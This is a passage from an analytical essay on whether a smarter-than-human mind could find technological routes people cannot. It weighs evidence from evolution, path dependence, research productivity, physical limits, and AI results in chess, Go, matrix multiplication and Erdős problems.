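Proteins may reflect a similar limitation. The forces that keep a protein folded are mostly tens or hundreds of times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this weakness made proteins easier to evolve. A small change to a loosely held chain often produces a slightly different protein that still works, while a change to a rigid structure is less likely to produce anything useful. Natural selection would then have favoured materials that were easy to modify over strong ones.

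Human engineers have surpassed biology on many measures. Aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest birds. Transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. Freely rotating wheels are common in human machines, but natural selection seems to have produced them only three times, always at molecular scale.

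These comparisons favour the engineers somewhat, because they measure what engineers were trying to improve. Unlike an aeroplane, a bird can grow from an egg, heal a damaged wing and live on insects. Some supposed mistakes of evolution may also have advantages. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole that causes a blind spot, which the octopus eye doesn't have. But the vertebrate arrangement puts the light-sensitive cells next to the rich blood supply they need. One of the three natural wheels, the enzyme that makes ATP, is extremely efficient, so local search sometimes finds a design close to the best possible.

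Still, evolution's record shows that billions of years of searching can miss much better designs. Yudkowsky also concludes from this record that engineers can reach designs that natural selection almost never does, because they can hold a whole design in their heads and fix problems they have only imagined. He expects advanced AIs to go further in the same direction.

The analogy is limited because engineers already have the abilities that let them succeed where evolution failed. They can plan ahead, change many parts at once, and throw a design away and start again. In the three-part example, someone who can change all three parts reaches 0.90, which is the maximum, so a smarter searcher could do no better. Larger designs might have peaks that only ten coordinated changes can reach, but we can't infer from evolution's failures how many there are or how high they go. A smarter mind could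 improve on human engineers by much less than engineers improved on evolution.

Human engineers tend to avoid at least one kind of design, in which every part affects every other. They divide a complicated machine into modules that affect each other only in agreed ways, so that separate teams can work on it, and this rules out many such designs. Living cells are a good deal like this and work well, so some of what engineers skip is clearly worth having. But even a mind that could follow all the interactions would find such a design harder to test and repair.

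Yudkowsky also gives a more general reason to expect gains from the unknown. A capable searcher looks for useful possibilities and ignores the useless ones, so uncertainty about what is out there should raise the expected gain. Suppose an untried route has a 10 per cent chance of halving a project's cost and is otherwise worthless. On average it is worth 5 per cent of that cost, so it is worth testing if the test costs less than that. But Yudkowsky admits that an appeal to unknown possibilities seems impossible to defeat, since it would sound just as convincing if the known routes were already the best.

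### Routes closed off by history

Like the giraffe's nerve, some human technology may owe its design to its history rather than to what works best. Economists use the term path dependence for cases in which early events, some of them accidental, shape much later choices. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. Paul David argued in 1985 that it survived because typists learned the layout most offices owned and offices bought the layout most typists knew, so a better layout could lose because it arrived late.

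In 1989 Brian Arthur showed how people can settle on the technology with less potential even when everyone chooses sensibly. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 in value for every thousand people who adopt it, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each newcomer compares the two as they stand and picks A. After five thousand adoptions A is worth 15. B would have been worth 19 if people had chosen it instead, but nobody has seen how good it could become because nobody has adopted it.

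Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in 1990. Much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from a wartime US Navy study, which they found badly controlled and probably influenced by August Dvorak himself. A government test in 1956 found no benefit from retraining typists on his layout. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more generally that if a better technology is worth more than the cost of switching to it, somebody can make money by arranging the switch, for instance by training typists for free and selling them keyboards. People who stay with an inferior technology may therefore be right to do so, because switching may cost more than it is worth.

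That reply is weaker if a smarter mind builds its own factories, because it wouldn't have to retrain anyone or match existing equipment. It could use better routes that we wouldn't find worth switching to. But many of those routes, like the Dvorak layout, are already well known, so they don't support the claim that there are better routes people can't describe.

Technologies that people dropped early are more relevant, because nobody knows how they would have developed. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that water-cooled nuclear reactors came to dominate largely because the US Navy had chosen them for submarines, and power companies then built on that experience. Other types, such as gas-cooled reactors, never received the same effort. Decades of development might have made one of them much better or exposed problems that nobody got far enough to find.

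### Whether good ideas are running out

Another reason to expect untried routes is that new ideas often combine old ones. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled research as a process like plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Each successful pair also adds a new idea that can be crossed with all the others. The number of possible combinations soon exceeds any realistic capacity to test them, and the paper's main conclusion is that growth is limited mostly by the ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

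If a small but steady share of combinations are useful, the stock of good untried ideas keeps growing. That favours premise 2, but the share might fall as the obvious combinations run out. The model counts against premise 4, because a mind that only produced more ideas would add to a stock that is already too large.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that progress takes more and more research effort. It defines research productivity as the growth rate that research produces, divided by the effective number of researchers. For computer chips, doubling the number of transistors in a given area took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.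 The paper found similar declines for most of the crops and medical treatments it examined, although productivity rose on one of its two measures for cotton.

Results like these fit a pessimistic view that Yudkowsky presents as an alternative to his own. On this view, most search spaces are enormous, the easy discoveries are made first, and each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the effort the last one took. If each step takes ten times as much thinking as the one before, a million times as much thinking yields only six more steps. Even a mind that could find better routes might gain too little from them to justify the search.

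Chips show why this doesn't refute the second premise. Their density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, an increase of about three-million-fold. Better designs remained to be found throughout that period, even though each doubling took more work. Bloom and colleagues measured how much work progress takes, not how good the remaining designs are.

The falling productivity could also come from staying close to known designs. Researchers who keep improving one kind of engine or crop will use up its easy improvements, even if better kinds remain unexplored. Bloom and colleagues thought it unlikely that new product lines made up for declines within old ones, since the economy-wide figures include new products and also show a steep decline. But they left open the possibility that nearly all the extra researchers went into improving existing products, with few searching for new ones.

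Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on how one measures them. Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage gain as a constant flow of ideas. American corn yields were around 100 bushels an acre in 1980 and then rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year, while research effort stayed about the same. Ideas got harder to find by the percentage measure, because 1.5 bushels is a smaller share of a bigger harvest, but not by the number of bushels added each year.

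Recent studies of American firms dispute the main conclusion. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed firms' patents over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity had stayed fairly steady, but firms were growing more slowly for other reasons. A patent may cover a trivial idea, so this doesn't show whether important ideas are as easy to find as before. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) avoids that problem by measuring output, and reports that returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, while innovations seemed to become obsolete faster. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes the slowdown in growth to markets that have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. If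 these accounts are right, the slowdown is weak evidence that good ideas are running out. But they cover only ideas that people found, so they can't show how good the undiscovered ones are.

### Where physics leaves little room

In some fields, a proof replaces this guesswork. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that the temperatures at which a heat engine takes in and gives off heat limit its efficiency. In modern terms, the largest fraction of heat it can turn into work is

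η = 1 − T_c/T_h

where T_h is the temperature of the heat source and T_c that of the surroundings that receive the waste heat, both in kelvin. With steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 25 °C, the limit is about 66 per cent. The best coal-fired power stations turn nearly half of their heat into electricity, so at those temperatures no redesign, however ingenious, could raise their output by more than about 40 per cent.

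Communication engineers have much less room for improvement than that. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that any noisy channel has a maximum rate at which people can send data with as few errors as they like. His result also sets the weakest signal that can carry data at a chosen rate. To approach the limit, engineers add extra symbols that let the receiver correct errors. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated such a code within 0.04 decibels of the limit, which means it needed less than 1 per cent more power than the theoretical minimum. Robert Gallager had described this family of codes in the early 1960s, but most engineers then neglected it for about thirty years. A smarter mind in 1970 might have seen its value at once, but today it could hardly reduce the power needed any further.

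A smarter mind could still improve other things. Chung's code worked on blocks of ten million bits, which would cause an awkward delay in a phone call, so there was room for codes that perform nearly as well with shorter blocks. Shannon's limit also applies to a given channel, and engineers often get more data through by changing the channel, for example by moving the transmitter closer, adding antennas or replacing a radio link with optical fibre. A fuel cell similarly avoids Carnot's formula by turning chemical energy into electricity without first making heat, although thermodynamics sets a different limit on it.

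Electric lighting went through such a change. A filament lamp shines because it is hot, and most of what a hot filament gives off is invisible infrared. Tungsten melts at about 3,400 °C, which limits such a lamp to roughly 50 lumens per watt, and ordinary household bulbs gave about 15. A light-emitting diode (LED) produces light by moving electrons between energy levels, without a glowing filament, and the best white ones now exceed 200 lumens per watt. LEDs also have a limit, at around 300 lumens per watt for white light that shows colours well. Someone who knew only the physics of filaments could have correctly predicted that filament lamps would never reach 100 lumens per watt, and wrongly concluded that the same limit applied to every kind of lamp.

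## Whether a smarter mind could have ideas that people cannot

The third premise, that a smarter mind could find the routes people overlook, covers two claims. The weak claim is that such a mind would find routes sooner than people, who would still find them eventually. The strong claim is that it would find routes that people could never find, or could never understand even with a patient explanation. The air conditioner illustrates only the weak claim, since people did invent it.

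The argument about routes depends only on the weak claim, because forecasters can use only routes that people can describe now. If a smarter mind takes a route that human engineers would have found in 2400, a forecast made today is as wrong as it would be if humans could never have found that route. The strong claim matters more to anyone who has to judge the mind's plans, because if it is true, even centuries more science might not help them.

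### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, rejects the strong claim. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied, in a passage quoted in the discussion post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, much as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no such aid could help, he argued, part of the world would have no explanation, and believing that is like believing in the supernatural.

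Deutsch's point about speed and memory rests on a result in computer science. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, and so can a person following written rules with a pencil. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch replied that even specialised hardware would give another species no permanent advantage. If aliens had a brain region for some insight we lack, engineers could build a device that computes the same signals and connect it to a human brain.

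A person can follow a program without understanding it, though. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by looking up rules in a book. A person could likewise work through a smarter mind's calculations by hand and learn nothing from them. One commenter on the post wrote that as a small child he could have learned to carry out logical operations without having any idea why he was doing it.

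Deutsch's remark about the supernatural also has a gap. Rees suggested only that our brains might be unable to explain some aspects of reality. If another mind could explain them, an explanation would exist, even if we couldn't follow it. To rule this out, Deutsch has to assume that people can explain whatever any mind can, which is what he set out to show. A person with enough added hardware to match the aliens would already be a smarter-than-human mind.

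In one American survey, more than a fifth of adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, at which people can't total a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thought nearly all of them could if they learned the necessary culture, and compared them to a friend who will never speak Mandarin because he doesn't want to badly enough. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch replied that some unknown feature of how adults treat such children could produce the same correlation. IQ tests can't settle the disagreement, because they measure how well people solve problems in an hour or so, and Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand with unlimited time.

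### Closed minds and chimpanzees

The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys are closed to electrons, for example. Since our brains also evolved, McGinn expected them to have limits too, and he proposed that we are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He argued that we cannot reach this property through introspection, which acquaints us with consciousness but not with the brain, or through our senses, which show us nothing in the brain that looks like consciousness.

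People have failed to explain consciousness so far, but that doesn't show that they never will. Auguste Comte was sure in 1835 that people would never learn what stars are made of, but spectroscopy revealed it within a few decades. Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't even ask about them, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. But we wouldn't notice any questions that we can't ask, so nobody can give a clear example of something people can't understand.

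Engineers can also use what they can't explain. Surgeons began using ether in 1846, and scientists still disagree about how general anaesthetics remove consciousness. So even if McGinn is right about consciousness, every technical route could still be within human reach.

Chimpanzees seem to be an example of minds that cannot have some of the ideas other minds can. A chimpanzee might learn that turning a key starts a car, but nobody could teach it why. Chimpanzees are also close relatives of ours, so a fairly small change in a brain can apparently open up a huge range of ideas. The analogy assumes that further changes would do the same again. Deutsch thinks there was only one such step, a jump to universality, and that apes haven't made it. He even guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if it were rewired. We can't tell whether further steps are possible, because we have only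 one to look at.

Machines and people might also end up with similar ideas. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) argues that AI systems will probably develop mental representations roughly similar to those of human experts, because experts learn to act on the fewest cues they need, which is in a sense the best solution to their problem. This seems most likely in fields where people get plenty of practice and quick feedback, and few designers have had either with technologies that don't exist yet.

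### What speed and memory can do

Deutsch accepts that speed limits what people can do in practice. He mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. A clerk who checked one tour a second would need 1.9 billion years to check them all, while a machine that checked a billion a second would need just under two years. In Deutsch's sense the clerk and the machine have the same range, but only one of them will ever deliver an answer. (Mathematicians have much quicker methods than checking every tour.)

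The same is true of routes to a technology. Once somebody has built the technology, the routes that nobody had found by then hardly matter. If one designer needs 300 years of thought to find a route and another needs four months, people will see the second designer's route, even if the first could have found it too.

Better thinking can also get more out of the same facts. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a forecasting tournament in which the best volunteers predicted political events more accurately than intelligence analysts who had classified data. Their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers' predictions 100 days ahead. But the paper quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that errors accumulate in any long prediction until more computing power no longer helps. A mind planning a long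 series of untested steps would face the same problem.

### Knowledge divided among specialists

Memory matters because an idea may depend on facts that no single person knows. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, observes that inventors have to learn what earlier inventors found before they can add to it. As knowledge grows, each generation must study longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams. Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

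Jones found the trends he expected in US patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s. The average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. The age data are the weakest, because Jones found birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors weren't a random sample.

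The online essay *Against the burden of knowledge* disputes that this burden makes ideas harder to find. It suggests that slow progress could instead be due to growing barriers between an idea and a finished product, or to badly designed scientific institutions. Even so, different specialists hold different pieces of knowledge, and a mind with enough memory could hold many more of them than any one specialist can.

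In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two groups of medical articles to propose that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, who lose blood flow to their fingers in the cold. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other effects, and the other reported that patients with Raynaud's could have abnormally viscous blood. The two groups didn't cite each other, and Swanson found no sign that anyone had connected them in print.

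Swanson later cited a controlled trial at Albany Medical College as support. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), describes 32 patients who took fish oil or olive oil capsules. Among those with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The report's summary gives its own physiological reason for trying fish oil and doesn't mention Swanson, so the doctors may have had the idea independently. If so, reading both literatures put Swanson only about two years ahead of them.

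By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had described six more links, which they recount in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996). One joined magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting evidence. The medical database they searched held eight million records, which make 32 trillion pairs. Reading the records at ten a day would take about 2,200 years.

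Most of those pairs are worthless, so memory alone isn't enough. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote software that listed words that appeared in the titles of both literatures, but they thought recognising a meaningful link took considerable expertise. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, recovered the fish-oil link with much more help from a computer, though they already knew what they were looking for.

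A plausible link can also mislead. In the mid-1990s Swanson and Smalheiser proposed mechanisms that might explain why women who took oestrogen seemed to develop Alzheimer's disease less often. In 2003 a large American trial found that oestrogen combined with progestin roughly doubled the risk of dementia in women aged 65 and over.

### One mind against a civilisation

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks it is a mistake to compare a machine with a single person. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that our ability to solve problems lies mostly outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and science. Even someone with great potential, if born ten thousand years ago, would never have learned to read. On this view, civilisations rather than individuals invent things, so a new mind would have to outdo all human designers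 together, along with their tools. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology.

Chollet is right about the comparison, but a smarter-than-human mind is already defined as one that outperforms groups of experts. His objection therefore doesn't refute the third premise, though it is a reason to doubt that anyone can build such a mind.

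Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He pointed out that each new human has to start learning from scratch, while a copy of a program starts with what the original has learned. The copies would avoid much of Jones's burden. But they would also share the original's blind spots, so a thousand copies might explore less of the design space than a thousand people with different educations.

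Yudkowsky also argued that people combine their efforts badly because they can only communicate through slow speech. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. But the crowd chose its moves by vote, which is a crude way to combine ideas, and still lasted 62 moves, far longer than most of its members could have managed alone. Chess is also hard to divide into separate jobs, whereas the team behind the microprocessor could split up work that none of its members could have finished alone.

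Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress in AI might then be 50 times faster. If research simply alternates between thinking and waiting for results, a gain that large requires that researchers today spend only about 2 per cent of their time waiting. If they spent half their time waiting, thinking faster could at most double the pace.

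He added that chess and Go programs had already surpassed the collective knowledge of human players, which disproves any general rule that one system can't outdo a civilisation. Those programs had the advantage of being able to determine immediately from the rules who had won a game.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used chess to test whether people can learn something new that a machine has found. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

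AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues compared the numbers along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred, z⁺, with those along a line it rejected, z⁻. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Many lists do, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. The result represents something that the preferred line has more of than the rejected one, and they treated it as a candidate concept.

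They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and then apply it to new positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also discarded concepts that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

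| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because this pattern of scores implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is weaker than the reported figure implies.

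In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the black king's defences. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness, so people could understand the idea even though a top grandmaster had missed it.

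The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players might simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and that some puzzles may have been harder than others. The study also can't show what share of a machine's ideas people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program. The players may not have fully understood the concepts. Nobody gave them a description of any concept, and Schut and colleagues also found the concepts hard to put into words.

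The first round of puzzles is closer to a forecaster's situation, since the grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's move without seeing its solutions. They knew all the rules and had plenty of time, but they matched its move in only a quarter of the puzzles. They would match it more often in ordinary chess positions, because the researchers had looked for positions where even two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

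## What machine search has found that people had not

Four grandmasters missing some of AlphaZero's ideas is fairly weak evidence for the third premise. Programs that found things a whole profession had missed for years would be stronger evidence. How much each case proves depends on its checker, the procedure that evaluates proposed designs. The rules of a game and a proof verifier give exact answers. A simulator can be wrong about the world, and a laboratory test covers only the conditions tested. None of the programs below is a smarter-than-human mind, because each did well only at particular tasks.

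### Go before and after AlphaGo

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players of the time would rarely have considered it. Using what it had learned from human games, the program estimated the chance of a person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, which doesn't by itself show that the move was good, but commentators later explained how the stone had supported others across the board.

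AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Its one loss came after Lee found a move that AlphaGo had also given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, so people can find such moves too.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have made. The comparison used 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per move. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made significantly better decisions. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions.

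Since a program did the grading, players could have raised their scores by memorising the openings it scored highly without understanding them. The timing also doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. Still, if professionals did learn from the programs, the better moves had already been within their ability. People had played Go for more than two thousand years, with a professional class for about four centuries, and had apparently left good moves untried because convention discouraged them.

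### Multiplying matrices in 48 steps

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two 4×4 matrices the usual way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices in seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to both the blocks and their entries takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Mathematicians count multiplications and mostly ignore additions because the entries can themselves be large blocks, which take far longer to multiply than to add.

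In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices using 48 scalar multiplications. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. Here the programs searched for matrix multiplication schemes, which are easy to check by multiplying out the algebra. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, equalled the best known result on 38, beat it on 14 and fell short on two.

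AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme used complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so the scheme didn't reduce the number of multiplications for ordinary matrices. About a month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a version that needs only fractions. Mathematicians found it by searching with transformations that turn one correct scheme into another. By September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) had presented a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, which works in any number system that allows division by two.

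Abraham Waksman had already gone below 48 in 1970 with a method that needs only 46 multiplications, but it assumes that ab equals ba. This holds for numbers but not for matrix blocks, so the method can't be applied repeatedly to large matrices as Strassen's can.

The reduction from 49 to 48 multiplications is also small. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying the 4×4 scheme five times recursively takes about 255 million multiplications, 10 per cent fewer than the 282 million in Strassen's method, and extra additions can offset some of that reduction. People have also discovered algorithms that need far fewer steps on enormous matrices, though these are useless at practical sizes. AlphaEvolve found a better design than people had in 56 years, but people understood it well enough to improve it within weeks.

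### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, in which other people had already solved the problems. This was useful in the same way as Swanson's searches of medical journals.

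AI systems have since solved some problems that really were open. To measure how often they can, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős* in August 2026, before testing any model on it. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems as the hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

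The checker was Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small trusted program called the kernel checks every step, and another program confirms that the model has proved the stated conjecture and hasn't redefined a term to make the conjecture trivial. A model could succeed by either proving or disproving the conjecture.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved two of the 68. Four other models solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

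| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved.

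Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. One example is 1, 2, 4 and 8, and another is 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest member of such a set of n numbers can be, and conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before Astra, the best construction had got it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes, so the conjecture is false. In problem 74, it also proved the opposite of what Erdős and two colleagues had suspected. Mathematicians who expect a statement to be true may spend most of their effort trying to prove it, which would help explain why nobody had found these answers.

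The solution to problem 548 is the most striking, because it is so simple. Erdős and Vera Sós proposed in 1962 that any network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network with no loops. Astra's proof counts the ways to put the n points in order and then choose a later point linked to the first. If the network has m links, there are exactly

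2m(n − 1)!

ways. Astra then showed by induction that if some tree with k points is missing from the network, there can be at most

(k − 2)n!

ways. Dividing both by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so the network has at most (k − 2)n/2 links. Any network with more links must therefore contain the tree. People had proved many special cases over 64 years without finding this argument, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "surprisingly short and elegant".

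This is good evidence that a smarter mind would find routes sooner than people would, but it isn't evidence that people couldn't understand them. Bloom has also reworked the solution to problem 1 in terms he finds more natural. Problem 571 may turn out differently. He thinks its proof is the hardest of the five and expects people to need some time to understand how it relates to earlier work.

The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model can have a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet include.

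### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the computing needed to find all ten at roughly $2,000. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, mostly the work of a model it hadn't released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the boldest claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems.

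Some of the results answered questions on Bloom's list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release. A quarter of the list was therefore solved in about two months. Astra's 3 per cent was the score of one model on a small budget, and is weak evidence of how many of the problems were within reach.

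OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

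Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that hadn't been checked in Lean.

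A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a preprint by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that parts of the written proof don't match the Lean version. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the one in the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

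If Hansen is right, mathematicians have a proof they can trust but no reliable explanation of it.

Some of the other papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Bad writing is a simpler explanation for this than ideas that are beyond people. Infobae quotes one mathematician who dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, and another who found that the papers he looked at did a better job of citing earlier work.

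It will take longer to learn how many of the ideas are new. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 groups for lemmas and constructions that other mathematicians might reuse. Xie tries to separate new tools from old ones and from new combinations of old ones, but the survey doesn't certify the proofs or establish that anything is new.

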